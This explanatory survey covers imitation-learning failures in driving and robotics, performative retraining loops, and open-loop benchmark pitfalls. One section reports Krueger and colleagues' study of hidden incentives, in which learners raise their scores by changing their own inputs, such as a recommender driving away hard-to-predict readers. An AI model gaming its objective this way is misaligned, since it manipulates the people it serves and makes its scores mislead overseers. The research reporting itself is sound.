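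*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, illustrates the problem with the example of a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone can achieve a low training loss by braking only when the light is on, but when the clone is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. A clone trained without seeing the dashboard would drive better.

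De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, except that one network in each pair could also see the previous action, for example as a symbol drawn on the screen. That network needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never caught up. In Pong, it had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned fewer points. They also cite other researchers' driving experiment in the video game GTA V, where a network that saw the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. When driving, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

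Researchers call this the copycat problem, after *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). That paper's adversarial training method reduced copying on six simulated control tasks but did not yet bring a significant improvement when the inputs were images. Many engineers avoid histories. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies act on the current observation alone, and proposes a compromise in which a vision-language model picks a few meaningful past frames for the policy to use. But a single observation can still reveal past behavior through a car's speed or an arm's joint positions, so dropping the history doesn't always prevent copying.

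### Cars that stayed stopped

A driving network can rely heavily on the car's own speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a single camera image and the current speed, using demonstrations from the CARLA driving simulator. A car stopped at a red light usually stays stopped at the next time step, so the networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. As a result, some cars stopped and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem, and counted it whenever a car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

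Driving networks trained on more data did worse outside their training conditions. In an empty, unfamiliar town with new weather, networks trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91 percent of trips and ran out of time on 4 percent, while those trained on 100 hours completed 55 percent and ran out of time on 42 percent. In the training town, both groups completed more than 96 percent. Codevilla and colleagues explain that extra hours of ordinary driving add many more examples of common behavior, such as waiting, but little variety.

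Codevilla and colleagues couldn't remove the speed input, because the network needs it to decide when to accelerate or brake. Instead, they also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed, which pushed it to find visual cues such as free road and green lights. This raised completed trips in the new town from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reduced the failures further by training the network explicitly to predict when to stop and go. Surprisingly, the few that remained were most common on empty roads, apparently because a moving car nearby could trigger a stuck car to set off.

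By 2023 the same shortcut had appeared in a leading benchmark, nuScenes, which is a collection of recorded drives. Researchers scored planners on it by displacement error, the distance between the planned position and where the human driver went. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) showed that a small network given the car's past path, which a human driver had produced, but no camera images could match planners that used cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path and kept only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". They compared the resulting network, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD. The errors below are averages over points one, two and three seconds ahead.

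| Planner | Displacement error (m) | Plans that cross a road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 2.47 |
| VAD, own motion and blank images | 0.46 | 3.71 |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 | 1.59 |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 8.62 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 3.82 |

When VAD received blank images, it could not detect any objects, but its displacement error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed it received, with the images unchanged, raised the error to 3.19 metres. When Li and colleagues set that speed to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, which is how the stuck cars in CARLA behaved.

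Planners can score well on this dataset by continuing their past motion, since 73.9 percent of it is driving straight ahead. A low displacement error can also accompany bad plans, as the last column shows. Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error in the table, but its plans crossed the road edge nearly twice as often as those of UniAD with the same own-motion inputs. Li and colleagues scored these planners only on recordings, so the results don't show how any of them would drive.

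### A causal mistake or an ordinary shift?

De Haan and colleagues call this failure causal misidentification. The previous state and action influence both what the policy observes now and what the expert does now. A feature that has no effect on the expert, such as the dashboard light, can therefore predict the expert's action. Once the policy drives, that correlation breaks, while the real reasons for braking still hold. If this diagnosis is right, a policy that uses only the true causes of the expert's actions will survive the shift, but finding those causes generally takes an experiment, such as switching the light on and checking whether the expert brakes.

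One remedy is to search for the subset of inputs the controller should use. The method trains one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. It then either runs the network with different subsets and records the total reward, or asks an expert what to do in states where the subsets lead to different actions. With 30 input features, as in Pong, there are about a billion subsets, so the method fits a simple model that scores each feature separately.

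On the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. The version that queries an expert also beat DAgger on those tasks with far fewer queries, but it did not work on the Atari games. The method requires each feature to carry separate information, and de Haan and colleagues tried it only on tasks where they had added the misleading feature themselves.

Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in those experiments is confounded in the strict sense. A confounder is a common cause that makes the observed relation between state and action differ from the relation one would find by setting the state experimentally. They argue that if all the relevant variables are in the data, the two relations agree:

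$$P(a_t \mid \mathrm{do}(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t).$$

They treat this as ordinary policy-induced shift, which they call feedback-driven covariate shift. Plain cloning would learn to ignore the light if it had unlimited data covering every state and a policy class that contained the expert. In practice data and models are limited, so the remaining error is concentrated in rare situations, such as a red light with the throttle still on, and the policy's own mistakes then keep the policy in those situations.

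Spencer and colleagues would therefore keep the inputs and change how much each recorded example counts. Their method, ALICE, runs the policy in a simulator, measures how its states differ from the expert's, and corrects the training loss for the difference. In the pedal example, de Haan and colleagues would hide the last pedal from the network, while ALICE would give more weight to the moments when the driver changed pedal. The correction can work only if the recording contains such moments. Both remedies need an expert, a reward or a simulator in addition to the recording.

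The diagnoses differ most clearly on the effect of more data. If Spencer and colleagues are right, enough varied demonstrations should stop a controller from copying its past actions, even when its last action is an input. Park and Levine (2026) come close to testing this in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They trained simulated robots on an endless stream of new demonstrations, generated by scripts that imitate the narrow, smooth movements of human demonstrators. Policies given the preceding 24 states as well as the current one fitted the demonstrations better but could perform worse.

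That rules out a shortage of recordings as the cause, but it doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues' argument, because even unlimited narrow demonstrations don't cover every state. Park and Levine leave open whether the policies were copying their own past behavior or whether a larger input space allows more shift of any kind.

Another of their experiments suggests that the scaling of inputs matters as well as the choice of inputs. They gave policies identical information but multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. Errors on the demonstrations were almost the same, yet success rates differed greatly. The demonstrations evidently didn't determine how to act in unfamiliar states, and the scaling influenced what the networks did there.

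Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right about one case, where the expert responds to a cause that the recording leaves out. Suppose the driver hears a siren that the car doesn't record, and brakes. In the recording, the driver's earlier braking is real evidence of a siren, so a clone is right to use it, and more data won't change that. But when the clone is driving, its own earlier braking isn't evidence of a siren. Spencer and colleagues still object that the expert-query remedy needs an expert who can answer during training.

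### Robot arms that rely on their own position

A robot whose camera measures an object's position inaccurately faces a similar situation. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) studied this problem on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators saw the object's true position, but Malili added random noise to the position that the policies received. Because people steer towards the object, the gripper's position also indicates where the object is. Malili calls this second source of information a proprioceptive anchor, since proprioception means sensing one's own body.

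A trained policy in effect combines the two estimates. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the noise in the reading and $V$ the variance of the anchor's error. The policy moves its estimate from the anchor towards the reading by a fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}.$$

To measure $\alpha$, Malili shifted the reported object position by 5 millimetres each way and recorded how much the policy's average action changed. With $J$ for the change in action per millimetre, the measure compares a policy trained on noisy readings with one trained on clean readings:

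$$\alpha = \frac{\sum J^{\text{noisy}}J^{\text{clean}}}{\sum (J^{\text{clean}})^2}.$$

The sums run over directions of movement and over states early in the demonstrations, before any grasp. A value of 1 means that the policy responds to the reading as strongly as the clean policy does, and 0 means that it does not respond to the reading at all. For diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, $\alpha$ was about 0.25 on the can task with 12 millimetres of training noise. A 10-millimetre error in the reading therefore moved the implied position by only about 2.5 millimetres.

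The formula predicted well once Malili had estimated $V$ from one trained policy, with an average error of 0.025 across ten new combinations of task, learner and noise level. When Malili estimated $V$ from the demonstrations instead, the average error was 0.37, because the trained policies relied on the anchor far more than a linear model of the data would justify.

On recorded states, a low $\alpha$ looks like protection against a faulty camera. Malili tested whether this protection held in closed loop by running the policies with a constant 10-millimetre offset in the reading. The closed-loop measure, $\rho$, is how far the gripper's position at its first attempt to close shifted per millimetre of offset, relative to the clean policy. If the anchor still protected the robot, $\rho$ would stay near $\alpha$, but $\rho$ was higher than $\alpha$ in all 24 noise-trained policies. Of the 15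 that passed checks set in advance, eight followed the offset fully and seven partly.

The protection fails because the policy now produces the gripper positions that serve as its anchor. If, for simplicity, each new anchor equals the previous estimate and $\alpha = 0.25$, the first estimate is off by 2.5 millimetres, the second by 4.4 and the eighth by 9.0. Until the gripper touches something, a constant 10-millimetre offset gives the policy the same inputs as if the object had really moved 10 millimetres, so a policy that can follow a moved object will also follow the error.

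The seven partial cases may therefore be policies that react weakly to any displacement. Malili tested this for the simpler learner, a standard feedforward network, by moving the real object while keeping the readings accurate. In all 16 networks, the gripper shifted only slightly more than it had under the false reading. Nobody has run that check on the diffusion policies, so some of their protection could be real.

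Policies that looked well protected on recorded states also tended to do worse at the task, even with perfect readings. The rank correlation between $\alpha$ and success was 0.93 across 16 diffusion policies, but only 0.34 for the feedforward networks. On the can task, diffusion policies succeeded every time after clean training, but only 22 percent of the time after training with 24 millimetres of noise. The 0.93 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Malili calculated it after seeing the data and the 16 policies come from eight configurations, each trained with two random seeds.

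In a stricter follow-up test on the can task, Malili trained diffusion policies at two new noise levels and recorded predicted success rates of 76.0 and 40.2 percent before running them. The measured rates were 75.8 and 37.5 percent, over 120 runs each. But a curve based on the amount of training noise, without $\alpha$, predicted these results equally well. Separating the effect of $\alpha$ from that of training noise would require policies with the same training noise and different $\alpha$. Varying the number of demonstrations might produce them, since going from 50 to 200 raised $\alpha$ from 0.36 to 0.60 for the feedforward network on the nut task. All of these results come from simulation with artificial noise and numerical inputs. Malili did not test camera-based policies, whose errors depend on viewpoint and on what blocks the view.

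## What happens when people and other systems adapt to the controller?

People respond to a learned controller on two time scales. Within seconds, a driver may brake because an automated car has started to merge. Over months, the same driver may learn that such cars always give way, and stop braking for them. The earlier notation covers the fast response, because drivers who always respond to a given situation in the same way are part of the dynamics, and $d_\pi$ includes the situations that their responses create. But when drivers learn, the dynamics change, so a policy that engineers tested last year may face different traffic today.

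### Drivers around automated cars

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) studied people in a driving simulator with an automated car that yielded, refused to yield, or responded to the human driver. The study fitted a linear rule that predicts the person's acceleration from the states of both cars, and found that people responded significantly differently to the three behaviors. A model of other drivers fitted around one driving policy may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the model reacts to the automated car instead of replaying recorded traffic.

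People's responses also change with repetition. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) considers an automated car that merges by nudging into a person's lane. Planners for such cars usually assume the person will slow down every time. This works for the first few encounters, but people then learn to ignore or avoid the car, and may speed up to keep it out. Sagheb and colleagues instead treat the person's strategy as a hidden state that the car's actions gradually change, so the car has to plan for the effect of each merge on later ones. Over more than 25 encounters, this approach kept its influence on people better than earlier methods did. The studies were small, with 11 people interacting with a drone and 20 driving a simulated car.

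*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars on public roads with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven one. Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars happened at higher speeds, but the difference remained when only cut-ins at similar speeds were compared (7.51 and 9.25 metres).

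Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will yield. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers may have learned that the car brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap feel safe. The evidence is inconclusive. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1 against 14.4 percent), whereas one would expect exploitation to make them more common. The typical car cutting in was also about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo car, so the short gap was widening. The recordings don't show whether drivers knew that the car was automated, so its driving style might explain the difference without any learning.

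Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra buffer, but the longer gap could invite more cut-ins and change the traffic again. Smaller field tests have also produced mixed results. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews one in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated cars, but showed no significant difference in car-following behavior.

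### A robot's errors and a person's new plans

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies home robots that fetch and move objects without being asked. A robot's mistakes compound because they leave objects in places that don't appear in the training data. Its successes free the person for other activity that may also be missing from the data. Patel and Chernova model these effects separately.

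In their model of mistakes, the robot errs with probability $\varepsilon_0$ at first, and every error raises that probability by $k$ until it reaches 1. This takes $S = (1-\varepsilon_0)/k$ errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot errs at every step from step

$$t = \left(\frac{\sqrt{L/2}+\sqrt{L/2+4\varepsilon_0 S}}{2\varepsilon_0}\right)^2,\qquad L=\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

onward. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent error rate and each error adds 5 percentage points. It then takes 18 errors to reach total failure, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives 435 steps. The bound is loose because the proof keeps the error rate at 10 percent throughout. In the model itself the average wait for the next error falls from ten steps to about one, and the robot fails completely after about 51 steps on average. A test on recordings would predict about five errors in that time. The model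 is pessimistic in another way, because nothing lowers the error rate again, even if the person puts everything back.

The other model concerns the person's goals. Suppose someone always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns because they are in a hurry. If the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. Let $V(\pi,g)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the person has goals $g$. Training on recordings maximises $V(\pi,g_0)$, where $g_0$ is the recorded goals, but the household gets $V(\pi,H(\pi))$, where $H(\pi)$ is the goals the person adopts around that robot. The policy chosen offline falls short if it serves the new goals badly. Patel and Chernova assume that the person and robot want the same thing, so in their model adaptation creates value that the robot may fail to capture. Another driver doesn't share an automated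 car's goals, and can adapt in ways that leave the car worse off.

Their simulations suggest that the robot's own errors caused much of the drop in performance. On recorded behavior, two existing methods had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677, where F1 penalises both missed and unwanted actions. With a scripted user, who retrieved misplaced objects but otherwise kept to the recorded routine, the scores fell to 0.264 and 0.296. With a language model deciding whether to accept, undo or redirect the robot's actions, they fell to 0.216 and 0.002. More than half of each method's total drop therefore occurred with the scripted user, who didn't deliberately respond to the robot. The simulated users couldn't adopt new goals, so the omelette effect remains untested.

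Patel and Chernova retrained the methods every five days on all past data, including the robots' own actions. With the scripted user, leaving out the actions that the user had rejected reduced the net share of actions saved by 14.3 percentage points, even though this seems like a sensible way to keep errors out of the next version. They suspect that the filtered data was even less like what the robot would encounter.

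### Retraining as a loop

Each time the controller is retrained, it learns from data that its previous version helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of this loop for predictive models. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

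Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The function $\mathcal{D}$ is called the distribution map. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a data point $z$, the loss in use is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A performatively optimal model minimises this quantity, known as the performative risk. Ordinary retraining instead minimises the loss on data from the previous model:

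$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it generates returns the same model. Such a model is the best one for that data, but another model might do better on the different data it would generate.

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the parameters $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss in $\theta$, which is positive when the loss is strongly convex. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. A shift in the data changes the slope by at most $\beta$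 times the shift, so it moves the minimum by at most $\beta/\gamma$ times the shift. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model.

As an invented example, let $\theta$ be how assertively a fleet of cars merges, and $z$ how readily other drivers make room. Merging gives the cars a benefit of $\theta z$ but adds $\theta^2/2$ in risk and discomfort, so the loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta z$. Suppose drivers learn to make room for assertive cars, so that $z$ averages $1+0.25\theta$. The slope of the loss is $\theta - z$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. If $\theta$ changes only the average of $z$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25.

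Each round of retraining sets $\theta$ to the average $z$ of the previous round. Starting from 0, $\theta$ goes to 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, and settles at 1.33. The expected loss, including the fleet's effect on the drivers, is $0.25\theta^2-\theta$. It is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where it equals $-1$, compared with $-0.89$ at the stable point. Retraining stops short of 2 because each round treats the drivers' behavior as fixed.

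Other responses by the drivers lead to quite different outcomes:

| Average of $z$ | Result of retraining from $\theta=0$ | Best $\theta$ for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| $1+0.25\theta$ | Settles at 1.33 | 2 |
| $1-0.25\theta$ | Settles at 0.8 | 0.67 |
| $1+0.75\theta$ | Settles at 4 | As high as engineers allow |
| $1-1.5\theta$, with $\theta$ kept between 0 and 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | 0.25 |

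In the last row, drivers block assertive cars so strongly that each version overcorrects for the previous one. A stable point exists at 0.4, but retraining never reaches it from this starting point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that convergence can fail in this way whenever $\varepsilon \ge \gamma/\beta$. They also prove that the performative risk may lack an interior minimum even when retraining converges, as in the third row.

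When the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of change in the data, stable and optimal models are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. If $\theta$ can't exceed 2 for the fleet in the first row, this bound is 1 and the actual gap is 0.67.

Real drivers may not respond smoothly. They might tolerate assertive merging up to a point and then all start to block it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps in the distribution map are common in practice and can quickly destabilise retraining. Strong convexity is also unrealistic for the weights of a neural network, though *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem in terms of the network's predictions. If two companies run fleets in one city, each fleet also changes the data on which the other retrains. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent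 Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) studies games of this kind.

### What changes when the state persists

Perdomo and colleagues assume that each deployed model produces independent data points from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, but the data points in a controller's rollouts aren't independent. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the deployed policy change both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in the environment that people have created by adapting to $\pi'$. An optimal policy maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi}$. A stable policy $\pi_S$ maximises $V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}$, meaning that no other policy earns a higher reward in the environment created by adaptation to $\pi_S$.

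These can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose a car waits a fraction $\theta$ of the time and goes otherwise. Waiting earns $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ and going earns $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$, perhaps because other drivers reward a car that sometimes waits. (Mandal and colleagues give only the formulas; the traffic interpretation is added here.) Going always earns at least as much as waiting, so the stable policy never waits and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. A car that waits a quarter of the time earns $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$. Retraining can't find this policy because waiting never earns more than going in any given environment.

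To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty for concentrating too much on particular states and actions. Their theorem guarantees convergence if the penalty's weight is large enough. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01 for rewards and transitions, the guarantee requires a weight above about 2 million. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the reward would have almost no effect on the policy.

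Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment respond gradually, as people presumably would. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the sensitivity assumption and considers mixtures of policies, but to do so, it adopts a weaker goal than optimality.

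For machines with continuous states, the physical stability of the system determines how much adaptation retraining can tolerate. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, consider

$$x_{t+1}=A_tx_t+Bu_t+w_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ a random disturbance. The matrix $A_t$ is random too, and its distribution depends on the policy, with a separate sensitivity $\varepsilon_t$ for each step. Cai and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable policy if

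$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}\nu_i<\tilde\mu ,$$

where $\nu_i$ grows with the largest state possible at step $i$, and $\tilde\mu$ is the curvature of the total cost. Early sensitivities count more because a change at the first step affects every later state.

If the system is stable whatever happens to $A_t$, a small enough sum of sensitivities meets the condition. If each $A_t$ can amplify the state by at least a factor $\zeta > 1$, the condition requires $\varepsilon_t$ to be below a constant divided by $\zeta^{T-t}-1$. With $\zeta = 1.2$ and 60 steps, this limit is about 280,000 times tighter at the first step than at the last. Breaking the condition doesn't prove that retraining fails. In a simulation of an investor trading ten stocks over 60 days, retraining with unstable dynamics diverged when the largest sensitivities came first or in random order, but the order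 didn't matter with stable dynamics.

The result applies only partly to traffic, because Cai and colleagues assume that the policy changes the spread of $A_t$ but not its average. Drivers who become steadily more aggressive towards cautious cars would change the average.

### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

Retraining that treats people's behavior as fixed gives a learner no incentive to change it. But a training method that accounts for the later effects of a learner's actions may reward the learner for changing people instead of doing its task better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The paper calls such an incentive hidden if it exists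 but the learner does not act on it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost half a point immediately and added a full point in the next round. They wanted the learner to consider only the current reward, and therefore always defect, and ordinary training almost always produced this behavior. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A copy that kept cooperating scored 0 per round, while one that kept defecting scored $-\tfrac12$, so selection favored the cooperators. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although the reward had not changed.

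Selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also ended up mostly cooperating in three of five runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. A learner that has been cooperating gets mostly the rewards that follow cooperation, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. This brought cooperation close to normal levels in most settings, though cooperation reached 20 percent in some small populations. The remedy did not work well in a toy news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the opportunity to shift inputs into every environment. Their experiments show that changing the training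 method can bring out an incentive to do so, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

A physical controller is usually supposed to change its own inputs. Good steering, for example, keeps the camera pointed at familiar views of the road. This becomes a problem when the inputs depend on people. Moving the merging fleet from 1.33 to 2 improves its score partly because other drivers learn to get out of the way, which registers in the loss as better driving.

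### How strongly do people respond?

None of the field studies above estimates $\varepsilon$ for a physical controller. Doing so would require deploying at least two policies, each long enough for people to adapt, and comparing the resulting traffic. The Waymo comparison shows that people behave differently around automated and human-driven cars, but not how their behavior changed over time or would change under another policy.

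*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that few methods model how drivers and automated cars adapt to each other, and that no large-scale data track both over time at different shares of automated traffic. Mandal and colleagues tested their theory in a grid world where the second agent followed a smooth response function they had chosen. With real drivers, even the sign of the response is uncertain, since people might make more room for an assertive car or learn to block it.

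## Why do tests on recorded data miss these failures?

Engineers usually test a learned driving policy on recordings before they let it drive. In this open-loop evaluation, every policy gets the same recorded inputs, including one that copies its own last action or one that other drivers would learn to exploit.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording contains the states the expert visited, so an open-loop test estimates the policy's loss over the expert's state distribution, $d_{\pi^*}$, rather than the policy's own, $d_\pi$. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such a test can't measure recovery from a policy's own mistakes. If the policy steers badly, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position.

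A recording also contains only one response to each situation, so a test that measures distance from that response counts every alternative as an error. Suppose the human driver stayed behind a slow lorry. A safe plan to overtake would have an error of several metres, while a plan that hits the back of the lorry may have a smaller error.

The other road users in a recording respond to the human driver, not to the policy being tested. *NuPlan* (2021), which proposed a benchmark for driving planners, gives the example of overtaking. Whether to finish the manoeuvre or drop back depends on what the other drivers do from moment to moment, but in a recording their actions are already fixed. The paper also says that drift makes open-loop tests hard to use beyond 3 to 8 seconds.

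Finally, an average error does not show whether the individual errors cancel or accumulate. Suppose two policies steer the example car on a straight road, and both are wrong by exactly one degree in every frame. One always errs to the right, while the other repeats the pattern right, left, left, right. They have the same mean absolute error and the same mean squared error. If nothing corrects the steering, the first policy takes the car across its whole margin in 1.7 seconds. The second never lets it stray as much as 2 centimetres, because every second pair of errors reverses the displacement from the pair before. The order of the errors also matters, since strict alternation between right and left keeps the car pointing slightly to the right on average, and it leaves the lane after about 14 seconds.

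### Steering error and successful trips

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how much these problems matter. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount and kind of data, the network's depth, the loss and other settings. They tested each network at several points in its training, both on recordings and on 25 trips through a town with other traffic. The networks only steered, and the expert program controlled the throttle and brake.

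In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, even among the better half of the networks. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15 percent (0.39²) of the variation in success. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way, while the other completed most trips.

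Changing the test recordings raised the correlation more than changing the error measure did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings came from drives in which the experimenters had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when the test included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to each side. These images show roughly what the front camera would see if the car were pointing the wrong way. Pomerleau had shifted and rotated images for a similar reason.

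With ordinary recordings, the best error measures reached 0.61 to 0.65. One used absolute instead of squared error, which gives less weight to large mistakes. Another checked only whether the network steered left, right or straight. A third, the thresholded relative error, counted the frames where the steering was off by at least a tenth of the human's steering angle.

Codevilla and colleagues also checked whether the design option with the lowest error drove best. They did this for six design decisions, such as the loss or the network's depth, in each of two towns. The option with the lowest mean squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, while a random choice would have been right in 4 or 5. The option with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10.

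They expected a further improvement from summing the signed errors over several frames, weighted by speed, which would separate the two one-degree policies above. The correlation didn't improve. One possible reason is that the errors are still measured along the human's path, where a bias that the policy would soon correct looks the same as one that would take the car off the road.

### Reversed rankings on nuPlan

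The nuPlan benchmark has a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, so researchers can score the same planner in both open loop and closed loop. The open-loop score compares the planner's path with the human driver's over 8 seconds. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations and measure progress, comfort and safety, with heavy penalties for causing a collision or leaving the road. In one closed-loop version, surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements, and in the second they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The planners receive exact maps and the true positions of other vehicles, so perception errors don't affect the scores.

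*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners with good open-loop scores tended to drive badly. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
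| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scene, IDM drove safely but got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open, a small network that receives the centreline of the route but no information about other vehicles, predicted the human's lane correctly. When PDM-Open drove, its errors fed back into its inputs and it eventually left the road.

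IDM also scored higher than every learned planner when the traffic replayed its recorded movements, so the fact that the simulated traffic follows the same rule as IDM can't fully explain why IDM did well. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on the benchmark, raises the shared rule as a possible explanation.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can rise without any improvement in its driving. Dauner and colleagues took the 8-second plans of PDM-Closed, kept the first 2 seconds unchanged, and trained a network to move the later points closer to where a human would go. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the closed-loop scores stayed the same because the simulator's steering and speed controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan.

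The last row of the table shows the effect of other drivers' reactions. A replay of the human's own drive is perfect by the open-loop measure, and it scores 94 when the other vehicles also replay their recorded movements. The score falls to 80 when those vehicles follow the IDM rule instead, because the human's path suited what the real drivers did at the time.

### A score based on outcomes

A recorded-data test can simulate what would happen if the car followed the plan, instead of measuring the plan's distance from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced such a benchmark, in which the planner sees real sensor data once and returns a 4-second path. According to *BLUE* (2026), a controller then drives a simple model of the car along this path while other road users follow their recordings, and the planner doesn't run again. *FlowR2A* (2026) notes that the benchmark selects scenes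 in which the car's past motion doesn't determine its future path, which makes it harder to score well by continuing straight ahead.

The resulting score is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

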